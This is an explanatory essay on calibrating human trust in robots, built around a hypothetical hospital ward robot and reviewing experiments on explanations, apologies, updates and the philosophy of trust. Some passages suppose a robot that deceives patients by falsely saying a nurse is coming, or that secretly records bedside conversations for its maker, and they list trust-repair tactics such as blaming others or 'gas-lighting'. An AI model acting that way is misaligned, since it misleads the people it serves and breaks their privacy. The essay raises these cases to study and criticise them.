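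Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points in the second mission. Ratings fell after the silent detour but stayed about the same after the explained one, which left a gap of 1.2 points between the groups. By the end, people whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed. The explanation still added 0.8 points on average, and the researchers found no sign that its effect depended on the outcome.

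In the failed mission, the robot's explanation was wrong on the most important point, because the riverbed had not fully dried. Participants couldn't have known this when they heard the explanation, since the river was out of sight. The robot gave the same reason before a good detour and a bad one, so the explanation could not help anyone tell them apart.

Some of the extra trust may still have been reasonable. A robot that turns off silently may have a broken sensor, whereas one that gives a relevant reason has at least shown that it is responding to its surroundings. Kox and colleagues present explanations as a way to prevent undertrust after unexpected behaviour, and they may well have worked that way in the successful mission. The experiment shows that an explanation can keep trust up, but this improves calibration only if trust would otherwise have fallen too far, and the experiment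 did not establish how much trust the robot deserved.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it. Only the robot that explained itself spoke, but its voice alone probably does not account for the result, since its routine announcements during training made no difference to trust. A stronger test would give some people true explanations and others false ones, provide a way to check them, and let everyone leave the robot.

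Other studies of explanations had different results. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that explanations helped people working with an unreliable robot but not those working with a very reliable one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that making a system more transparent left people worse at catching its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

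Wischnewski and colleagues' classification has categories for performance and process, but none for explanations of a robot's purpose. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) describes an experiment that includes all three. Participants read about a robot and rate their trust, then watch a video that gives them good or bad news about its performance, process or purpose, and rate their trust again. The change in rating measures how much each kind of news affects trust. Judging whether trust changes by the right amount also requires a measure of what the robot can do.

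### Letting people see it fail first

Drivers of partly automated cars mostly learn the system's limits by watching it fail on their first few drives. Pagliarani and colleagues instead propose "capability onboarding," planned sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

On the ward, a trainer could lie on a bed while Ruth watched the robot attempt 20 handovers. At a 75 per cent success rate, about five would fail, and she would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Carl could watch 20 handovers to someone sitting up, with a 67 per cent chance of seeing no failures. An hour's demonstration could correct both nurses' trust. It would not work for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 handovers unless the trainer deliberately caused it.

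The evidence for this method is mostly indirect. Johnson and colleagues found that a training phase helped people calibrate their trust, according to Wischnewski and colleagues. In an experiment with automated vehicles, Khastgir and colleagues told people what the vehicles could and could not do, without making them watch failures. This information raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and it reduced accidents with the less capable one. People apparently used that vehicle more safely because they knew where it would fail, although their trust ratings alone could have suggested overtrust.

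People may not retain what they learn from watching a robot fail. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants rated a bathing-assistance robot three times. The robot began making errors before the second rating, and participants then rated it as less reliable and less technically competent. By the third rating, both scores had almost returned to their original levels, although the robot had kept making errors. Participants may have decided that the errors were harmless, in which case it could have been sensible to raise their ratings again. But if they had got used to the errors, a nurse who saw five spills in training might feel as confident in the robot a month later as if she had never seen them.

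### Matching appearance to ability

A robot's looks can mislead people about its abilities before they see its success rate. Designers can try to avoid this by choosing a body, face and voice that suggest only what the robot can do.

Appearance can affect trust, but did not always do so in the research Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed. In an experiment led by Ewart de Visser, participants worked with a human, an avatar or a computer whose reliability fell from 100 per cent to 67, then 50, then 0. They considered the more human-like agents more trustworthy. In a study by Jensen and colleagues, people thought a more human-like system was more benevolent but did not rely on it any more or less. Christoforakos and colleagues found no effect of human-likeness. Wischnewski and colleagues call any trust gained through appearance unwarranted.

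Companies have a commercial reason to make robots appealing. Pagliarani and colleagues describe home robots with expressive faces and plush surfaces, and cite research in which cuteness made robot faces seem more trustworthy. They recommend setting expectations low, because Paepcke and Takayama found in an experiment that people with low expectations were less disappointed and thought better of the robot. But someone who is pleasantly surprised by a robot can still misjudge how well it does its job.

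None of these results shows that people calibrate their trust better when a robot looks plainer. Removing the ward robot's round face might help Daniel, who trusts it because of the face, but Carl already trusts it too little and might avoid a plainer one even more. Making particular limits visible would be more precise. Pagliarani and colleagues cite work by Kwon, Huang and Dragan on robots that use movement to show what they are unable to do. For example, a robot might strain visibly at a heavy box so that people can see what it is trying to do and why it can't. This would show people one limit without reducing their trust in the robot's other abilities.

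### Cues that respond to the user

An always-on display shows Ruth and Carl the same figure, even though they make opposite mistakes. An adaptive cue appears only when someone seems to be relying on the robot too much or too little.

Okamura and Yamada tested such cues in a pothole-finding task. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, a cue appeared when a participant relied on the system while its accuracy was low, or did not rely on it while its accuracy was high. Participants who received these cues performed better than those who continuously saw information about the system's performance, possibly because people stop looking at a constant display.

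The ward robot could use the same rule. It would alert Ruth when she walked away from a patient who was lying down, and tell Carl when he took over a handover that it would almost certainly complete. To do this, it would need a good estimate of its success rate in each situation and would have to interpret the nurses' behaviour correctly. Carl, for example, may take the cup just because he is already standing by the bed, and a robot that corrected him every time would soon annoy him. When the robot's estimate shows that it is likely to fail, it might do better to stop and ask for help.

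Chen and colleagues went further with a robot that chose its actions using an estimate of how much a person trusted it. The robot based this estimate on the person's behaviour while the two cleared a table together, and the team performed better as a result. But people's trust may not have become more accurate, because a robot can work around a person's misjudgement without correcting it. If the ward robot learned to leave Carl's patients alone, the ward might run more smoothly, but Carl would still misjudge the robot as much as before.

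### Lowering trust as well as repairing it

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, set out a model of how trust changes when a person and a robot work together for months or years. Each member of the team predicts how trustworthy the other is, decides how far to trust them, and revises the prediction after seeing what happens. They call this passive calibration. In active calibration, the robot also estimates what the person thinks of it, and does something about it if it concludes that the person is mistaken.

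If trust is too low, the robot tries to repair it, for instance by apologising, explaining an error or promising to improve. If trust is too high, the robot tries to lower it. This is called trust dampening. The robot might warn that it could do badly, admit to low confidence or show examples of its past failures. Dampening is also appropriate after a lucky success or a mistake that nobody noticed. For example, the robot could tell Ruth about the spills she had missed.

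The model's main new idea is "relationship equity", a running balance of the good and bad experiences between two partners. It draws on Gottman's research on couples. Partners with a high balance can work together informally, and a failure does little damage. If the balance is low, even a small failure may do a lot of damage, so the partners need explicit rules. For example, the hospital might require the robot to ask permission before every handover.

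The same goodwill could make calibration worse. After a pleasant year with the robot, Ruth might forgive several spills that were early signs of a worn gripper. de Visser and colleagues predict that well-calibrated trust builds equity and that miscalibrated trust reduces it, but a nurse who never learns of the robot's failures could overtrust it and still build up plenty of goodwill. They offer their predictions for researchers to test and deliberately leave open how to measure trust.

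They also propose that a robot should predict when it is about to fall short of a person's expectations. Suppose the ward robot warns before each of its 200 handovers to patients lying down, but not before its 800 handovers to patients sitting up. At its usual success rates, the results would be as follows.

| | Handover fails | Handover succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot warned the nurse | 50 ("hits") | 150 ("false alarms") |
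| Robot gave no warning | 16 ("misses") | 784 ("correct rejections") |

According to the model, trust should be repaired after the misses, and false alarms will make trust less accurate. But a successful handover does not contradict a warning such as "I fail about one time in four with patients lying down". A nurse who believed that warning should expect the 150 successes. They would undermine her trust in the warnings only if the robot had told her that it was going to fail, so the wording of a warning matters as much as its timing.

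### When an apology makes calibration worse

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, published in December 2025, measured how much trust people regain after a robot apologises. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work, delivering foam blocks for a wall and counting the bricks left in a store. The robot showed a happy face when it succeeded, but when it failed it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 65.3 before the students worked with the robot.

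| | Delivering blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of lost trust regained | 44% | 38% |

No group in the experiment saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing or from answering the same questions again. Results from other studies conflict. Among those Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, one found that apologising worked better than denying the error, another found that promises and explanations worked better than apologies, and two found that apologies had no effect.

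In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth rose after the apology from the mid-60s to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Esterwood and Robert similarly found that attempts at repair made a robot seem more benevolent and honest but generally did not change people's view of its ability. This is fairly good for calibration, because an apology is poor evidence of ability. Participants also became less willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task after repeated failures, with 90 per cent willing after one failure but only 63 per cent after two.

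An apology can make calibration better or worse, depending on whether the failure has left the person's trust below or above the robot's actual success rate. Suppose a nurse's trust falls from 90 to 80 after a spill, and an apology brings it back to 85. If the robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the apology cuts her error from 15 points to 10. If it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the apology doubles her error from 5 points to 10. A friendly face has the same problem, but it raises trust all the time, not only after a failure.

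The robot therefore needs a reason to think that trust has fallen too far before it tries to restore it. Restoring trust can't be the goal in itself, because some repair methods could raise trust by misleading people about what the robot can do. Besides apologies and explanations, de Visser and colleagues list blaming somebody else and "gas-lighting", which means stating that no error occurred.

An apology may also fail with the people who trust the robot least. In the Virginia Tech experiment, the five participants with the most negative attitudes towards robots trusted it even less after its first apology. Several said that on a noisy building site they would prefer immediate action. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their preference makes sense. If the robot sends a photograph of the bricks with its count, a worker can check the count and trust it accordingly.

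### When an update changes the robot

All of these methods help people learn what a robot can do, but a software update can suddenly make that knowledge outdated. For example, an update might greatly improve the ward robot's handovers to patients who are lying down but make its handovers to other patients slightly worse.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 800 patients sitting up | 98% | 94% |
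| 200 patients lying down | 75% | 95% |
| All 1,000 patients | 93.4% | 94.2% |

The updated robot is better on average, but a nurse who learned its original limits and uses it only for patients who are sitting up sees failures triple, from 16 to 48 in every 800 handovers. She also still carries cups to patients who are lying down, although the robot could now deliver nearly all of them. Her trust was accurate before the update, but it is now too high for patients sitting up and too low for those lying down.

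*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a formal definition of an update that avoids the first of these errors. It concerns AI systems that classify cases, such as one that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> be the old system and *h*<sub>2</sub> the new one. Let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the system in case *x*, and *A*(*x*, *u*) that *u* is the right action in that case. The update is "locally compatible" with what the user has learned if, for every *x*,

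[*m*(*x*) ∧ *A*(*x*, *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)).

The rule requires the new version to be right wherever the user trusts the system and the old version was right. A robot's success depends partly on chance, so a practical version of the rule would require that its success rate not fall in any situation where users have learned to trust it. The ward robot's update breaks this rule. An update that only improved handovers to patients lying down would satisfy it, but the nurse would still undertrust the robot with those patients until somebody told her about the improvement.

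It is uncertain how quickly people notice such changes for themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. But in one study that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, people whose system dropped from perfect reliability to 80 per cent rated it as less reliable than did people whose system had been at 80 per cent all along. The difference may depend on how visible the errors are. A nurse will notice a robot that has begun to drop one cup in five much sooner than one whose failures have risen from 2 in 100 to 6 in 100.

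A useful notice about the update would give the robot's new success rate for each kind of patient. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely notifying people of an update can help restore trust after failures. But if the nurse were told only that the robot had been updated, she would not know which handovers had become better and which worse. If she assumed that updates always improve things, she would trust the robot more even with the patients it now serves less well.

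The hospital should also start a new record after each update. If it adds 800 new handovers at 94 per cent to 8,000 old ones at 98 per cent, the chart will show 97.6 per cent, and a nurse who trusts it will overestimate the updated robot. Starting a new record is harder with a robot that learns continuously, because there is no single day on which to do it. The hospital could show only the latest 200 handovers, but a robot with a true success rate of 94 per cent would then typically score anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent, so the chart could easily hide a change in performance.

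## Is performance the right thing for trust to match?

Some philosophers and robotics researchers think a robot's latest success rate at delivering cups is only part of what a nurse's trust in it should match. Others deny that her attitude to a robot is trust at all.

### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. She holds that people who trust someone depend on that person's good will. They give that person a chance to harm them and expect the person not to take it. Reliance doesn't require good will. For example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

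According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alarm clock can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone. A robot seems to be like the clock in this respect. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) brings social scientists and roboticists together to discuss the problem. Its sociologists describe trust between people as a commitment on both sides that lets each make demands on the other. Ruth can tell Carl that he owed her a warning, but it would be odd to say this to the ward robot. A sociologist could conclude that robotics researchers are making a "category error" and studying something other than trust.

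Wacquez and colleagues also quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, whose view is the hardest to reconcile with calibration. Hertzberg thinks that a person who relies on somebody still judges what they do, while a person who trusts somebody accepts their judgement. Amina keeps judging the robot, lowering her opinion of it whenever a patient lies back. On Hertzberg's view, her attitude resembles trust less the more carefully she calibrates it.

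Lee and See saw part of this difficulty. They grant that automation has no intentions of its own but say it embodies its designers' intentions. Suppose the company that makes the ward robot knew that the gripper slipped when wet and hid the test results. Ruth could reasonably feel betrayed, and she would be right to blame the people who hid the results.

This answer explains how people who use robots can be betrayed, but the people Ruth trusted were at the company. Their good will is poor evidence that the robot grips well, and it doesn't change when a patient sits up. Her trust in the company therefore can't replace an accurate view of the robot. Trust in the company still deserves study, because a nurse who distrusts the company may refuse an excellent robot. Wacquez and colleagues complain that research on social robots almost entirely ignores trust in the institutions that build and deploy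 them.

A better defence of calibration is that it doesn't depend on the word "trust". Lee and See reserve "reliance" for behaviour, but many philosophers also use it for an attitude. Richard Holton, for example, says that people rely on something happening when they plan on it happening. A nurse can plan on a robot's success with too much or too little confidence, and the effect on the patient is the same whether she calls this trust or reliance. Philosophers also disagree about what turns reliance into trust. Relying on someone's good will cannot be enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim.

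Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as a question about what a concept of trust should do. It should distinguish trust from reliance, have explanatory power, fit people's emotional responses and account for distrust. Lee and See's definition accounts for distrust and helps explain why people use or reject machines. But it doesn't include Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, or explain why someone might feel betrayed and not just disappointed. These are serious gaps in a general theory of trust, though they matter less to a hospital that wants to prevent spills.

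An experiment Lee and See describe suggests that people do treat machines differently from other people. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could hand over control of a pump. Some thought they were handing it to another person, but the same automatic controller ran the pump in every case. Participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed person if they thought others saw *them* as untrustworthy. This had no such effect on delegation to the machine, which depended more strongly on how much they trusted it. Concern for how a partner sees them, which the sociologists consider part of trust, therefore mattered only with a supposed human. The simpler attitude that Lee and See describe better predicted what people did with the machine.

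Wacquez and colleagues end by proposing a broader idea of trust that both disciplines could use. They suggest treating trust as a practical way of engaging with the world, which people often adopt without reflection. A porter who walks past the robot's arm without wondering whether it will stop trusts it in this way. His habit is reasonable if the arm always stops but dangerous if it stops only nine times in ten, so even unreflective trust can be well or badly calibrated. Wacquez and colleagues also describe calibrating trust as often more desirable than maximising it.

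### Does trust have a moral part?

Suppose the ward robot delivers every cup but calms anxious patients by telling them a nurse is coming when nobody has called one. A nurse who knows only its delivery record won't know that it misleads patients. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who study how people judge robots, argue that trust in a robot has moral dimensions as well as performance ones.

Ullman and Malle's questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, asks people how well words such as "skilled", "consistent", "principled" and "sincere" describe a robot. People rate each word from 0 to 7 or answer that it doesn't fit. An early version had four scales, for reliability, capability, ethics and sincerity. In 2019 they tested it on 798 people, using scenarios in which a robot's behaviour became better or worse in one of these respects. The changes affected the corresponding scales,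 but the results fitted two dimensions better than four, one combining reliability with capability and the other combining ethics with sincerity.

People can therefore distinguish a robot's performance from its moral qualities when a questionnaire gives them words for both. They may not think about a robot's sincerity unprompted. Participants in Chita-Tegmark's experiment marked questions about social trust as not applicable more often than other questions.

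In *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021) asked 326 people to judge a mobile guide robot that had made an error. People considered the robot more capable when it identified its mistake and said it would put it right than when it simply apologised. But they liked the apologetic robot better, and only the apology increased their intention to use the robot. Cameron and colleagues conclude that trust in robots may extend beyond beliefs about capability.

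Likability may affect people's trust, but it doesn't follow that trust *should* match it. A robot's apology, for example, is poor evidence of its ability. There is a much stronger case for including honesty in the standard, because a patient who believes a robot's false promise of help may not press the call button.

Cameron and colleagues also warn that researchers and participants may mean different things by "trust" without noticing. Carl may give the ward robot a low score because it seems cold, while the researcher thinks he expects it to drop the cup. Asking about performance and honesty separately, as Malle and Ullman do, reduces this risk.

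Lee and See's idea of purpose covers some of the moral part. When they sorted earlier studies under their three headings, they put loyalty, fiduciary responsibility and the motive to lie under purpose, and integrity and confidentiality under process. But when they apply purpose to machines, they mean what the designers intended. If the designers wanted the robot to soothe patients with false promises, it works as intended when it makes such promises. Knowing the robot's purpose would help a nurse predict this behavior, but not judge whether it was acceptable.

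The definition of trust has a similar gap, because it concerns the goals of the person who trusts. A night nurse who wants a quiet ward might find the lying robot very helpful. The robot would fail her only if she also wanted patients to know the truth.

Calibration can deal with much of this if the robot's job includes honesty. Suppose the robot tells patients 100 times that a nurse is coming, and this is true 80 times. If Ruth thinks it is true 95 times, she overestimates the robot's honesty by 15 percentage points, just as she might overestimate its handovers. Fairness is harder to measure this way. If the robot reaches talkative patients in five minutes and quiet ones in fifteen, a hospital can record both times, but people must still decide whether the difference is unfair or reflects what the patients need.

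### What a robot can do and what it is trying to do

A robot's success rate also depends on which tasks it attempts. Xie and colleagues showed this with simulated drones whose capability and risk tolerance they set separately. In the search task, capable drones succeeded 100 per cent of the time in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms. The less capable drones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms.

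A capable drone that flew only in storms would therefore have the same success rate as a poor one that flew only in clear weather. Someone who knew only that this rate was 66 per cent would expect both to perform equally well, and would be badly wrong if the weather changed.

After watching the drones search, participants could tell the better ones from the worse ones to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the better drones' capability at 0.52 on average and the worse drones' at 0.29. But some participants mistook caution for skill. Among those who thought they were working with a robot, 22.5 per cent of those with a poor, cautious drone judged it highly capable and cautious. Among those who thought a human was directing the drone, 52.5 per cent made this mistake. Xie and colleagues suggest that the cautious drone's safer choices led to more successes.

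People also applied what they had learned about the drone's capability and intention to different tasks, a difference that a single trust score would not show. Their ratings of its capability changed less when it moved on to making maps, which required the same ability to take photographs in bad weather, than when it moved on to fighting fires. Their ratings of its appetite for risk changed less when it moved on to fighting fires, which again required it to choose between safer and riskier targets.

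Beliefs about the drone's intention were especially useful for predicting whether participants would let it decide. Xie and colleagues compared statistical models using AIC, a measure on which a lower score means a better balance between fit and simplicity. Leaving capability out of the full model raised the score by about 39 points, while leaving intention out raised it by about 84. Capability, however, was the stronger predictor of how much people said they *trusted* the drone. People apparently gave more weight to what the drone was trying to do when deciding whether to give it control than when rating their trust in it.

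"Intention" in this experiment meant little more than willingness to take risks, which is neither good nor bad in itself. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people need to know both what a robot is aiming to do and how well it can do it. This is a smaller claim than Malle and Ullman's.

This claim fits calibration quite easily, since the researchers knew how much risk each drone would actually take and could compare that with participants' beliefs. Xie and colleagues say that robots should help people calibrate their beliefs about intention and capability as well as their overall trust. Telling people the success rate for each kind of weather, the specificity Lee and See recommend, would solve part of the problem. People would still need to know whether the drone would take off in a storm when they wanted it to stay on the ground.

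A robot's intentions also affect when it fails. A weak gripper may drop any patient's cup, but a robot that misleads patients to keep them quiet will do so mostly when the truth would upset them. Thirty honest answers to questions that upset no one are therefore poor evidence that it will answer an upsetting question honestly. To find out whether a robot is honest, an evaluator should test it in situations where honesty conflicts with its other aims.

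### Whose purpose sets the standard?

The usual standard for trust is how well a robot does the job it was built for, but this causes problems if the job is bad for the person using it. Suppose the maker of the tea robot also built it to record bedside conversations, and sells the recordings. The robot delivers 95 per cent of cups without a spill and records every visit. The table shows how often it does what each party wants, compared with an otherwise identical robot that records nothing.

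| | Robot that records | Robot that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, who wants recordings | 100% | 0% |
| Ward, which wants tea delivered | 95% | 95% |
| Patient, who wants tea and privacy | 0% | 95% |

The maker's purpose can't be the right standard for trust, because by that standard a more reliable microphone makes the robot more trustworthy, and a patient who trusts the robot completely is well calibrated.

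Lee and See's definition of trust gives a better answer because it refers to the goals of the person who trusts, and the maker's purpose shouldn't determine what counts as success for someone else. Judged by the patient's goals, the recording robot fails on every visit, however well it serves its maker.

Baier analyses trust as one person entrusting another with the care of something, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. The patient entrusted the robot only with a cup of tea, so recording her conversation would be wrong even if the hospital wanted the recordings to improve her care. A test of the robot should therefore also check that it leaves alone whatever people haven't entrusted to it.

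The patient can't check this by watching the robot. She can see it bring her tea, but she can't see it send out a recording, so her trust would be the same whether or not the microphone was on. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, her trust would be unwarranted with respect to privacy. She needs someone independent of the maker to inspect the robot, which again raises the question of which institutions deserve trust.

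Letting each user set the standard also causes problems, because a user's wants can conflict with each other or with what other people want. A patient who must not drink before an operation may ask the ward robot for water. If the robot refuses, it fails to do what she asked but helps her get safely through surgery, which she presumably wants more. Carl might want the robot to hide that he missed a round, but the hospital and the patients have good reason to want it to refuse.

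Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose that a machine should put shared goals first when they conflict with the goals of the person working with it. They give a military commander's goal as an example of a shared goal. This rule works reasonably well in a team whose members accept the commander's authority. But it would not protect a patient from the recording robot if the hospital had agreed to the recordings and called them a shared goal.

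Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks who decides whether a machine has met expectations, and suggests an organisation's evaluators, the courts or society at large as possible answers. Measuring calibration can't settle this question, because it means comparing a person's trust with a standard that somebody has already set. Performance is therefore still a suitable thing for trust to match, provided that whoever evaluates the robot states whose goals they are measuring and what the robot must not do while pursuing them.

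### From matching trust to responding to people

John Lee later came to think that calibration was not enough. In *Trusting Automation* (online 2021, print 2023), Chiou and Lee argue that research on calibration neglects how people and capable machines influence each other, and how well the whole system cooperates and recovers from trouble. They say designers should support a continuing process of trusting, rather than aim to maximise trust or even to calibrate it. They analyse this process through the situation, the signals that people and machines exchange, the order of their interactions and the strategies they adopt.

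The machine's part in the process is "responsivity", which Chiou and Jessica Lee define as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. Such a machine detects when its partner has missed a signal, makes clear who is doing what, and reports in good time when it can't do a task. A fast response can still be a harmful interruption. If the ward robot brings a cup while Amina is changing a dressing, its log may record a prompt delivery even though she would have preferred it to wait.

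Chiou says that Lee and See's working model suits supervisory control, in which a person watches a machine and decides when to step in, but is less suited to jobs in which the person and the machine keep adjusting to each other. She still calls their 2004 definition of trust robust, and thinks that narrow and broad concepts of trust can coexist.

In the broader view, people still need timely information about a machine's limits, but its capability can vary with the person it works with. The horizontal axis of Lee and See's diagram treats that capability as fixed. A robot that has learned Carl's habits may choose a good moment to interrupt him nine times in ten, but only six times in ten with a new nurse. The broader view also treats the person and the machine as a pair, so the pair's success can't all be attributed to the robot.

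The broader view does not yet have an agreed way to tell when somebody's trust is misplaced, whereas calibration shows that Ruth's trust is 22 points too high with patients who are lying down. Chiou and Jessica Lee describe five working criteria for responsivity and found substantial support for each in earlier research, but they had not yet turned the criteria into a finished instrument and tested it on people. A robot can also gain unwarranted trust by appearing responsive, as the attentive but incompetent robot dog did in Manor and colleagues' experiment. An evaluator could count how often a robot's responses help and compare that figure with what people expect, but responsivity would then be one more capability for trust to match.

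A responsive robot might also try to sense how much its partner trusts it. Wacquez and colleagues report that one system distinguished trust from mistrust in people's faces with 84 per cent accuracy, while systems using heart rate or skin conductance reached just under 70 per cent. Suppose nurses distrust a robot in 100 of 1,000 encounters, and the face-reading system is right 84 per cent of the time whether or not they trust the robot. It will correctly detect distrust 84 times and falsely report it 144 times, so most of its reports of distrust will be wrong. Even a correct report would not show whether the nurse's distrust was a mistake. Wacquez and colleagues leave open whether robots need such abilities, because people may happily use a robot with no social intelligence.

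### Interdependence

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw start from how people and robots depend on each other. In 2014, they and several colleagues set out a method called Coactive Design, in which designers divide a job into parts and ask, for each part, whether the robot can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or can't do it at all. They ask the same about the person. They also ask whether help from the other partner is necessary or would make the work faster or more reliable. From the answers, designers can tell what the partners need to be able to see, predict and direct in each other's work.

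On the ward, the robot succeeds in 150 of 200 handovers to patients lying down. Suppose that 40 of its 50 failures happen because it lets go of the cup too soon, and that a nurse can prevent these by saying "now" when the patient has a firm grip. Together they would succeed in 190 handovers, or 95 per cent, with no change in the robot's own abilities. Lee and See's diagram would lead a hospital to ask how far a nurse should trust a robot that succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Johnson and Bradshaw would ask which part of the handover needs her help. Lee and See admit that treating reliance as a choice between using a machine and not using it is a simplification, and in this example it leaves out the option of using the robot and helping it.

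The method still needs accurate beliefs about performance, and it needs more of them. If the handover has four parts and the robot can do each with or without help, a nurse has eight success rates to learn, some of which will change with the patient's position. She will probably learn only a few, so designers have to decide which ones matter most.

A nurse must also know which success rate applies at the moment. After a month of working beside the robot, she may think it succeeds 95 per cent of the time with patients who are lying down. But if she leaves the bay, nobody is there to say "now", and the robot's success rate falls back to 75 per cent.
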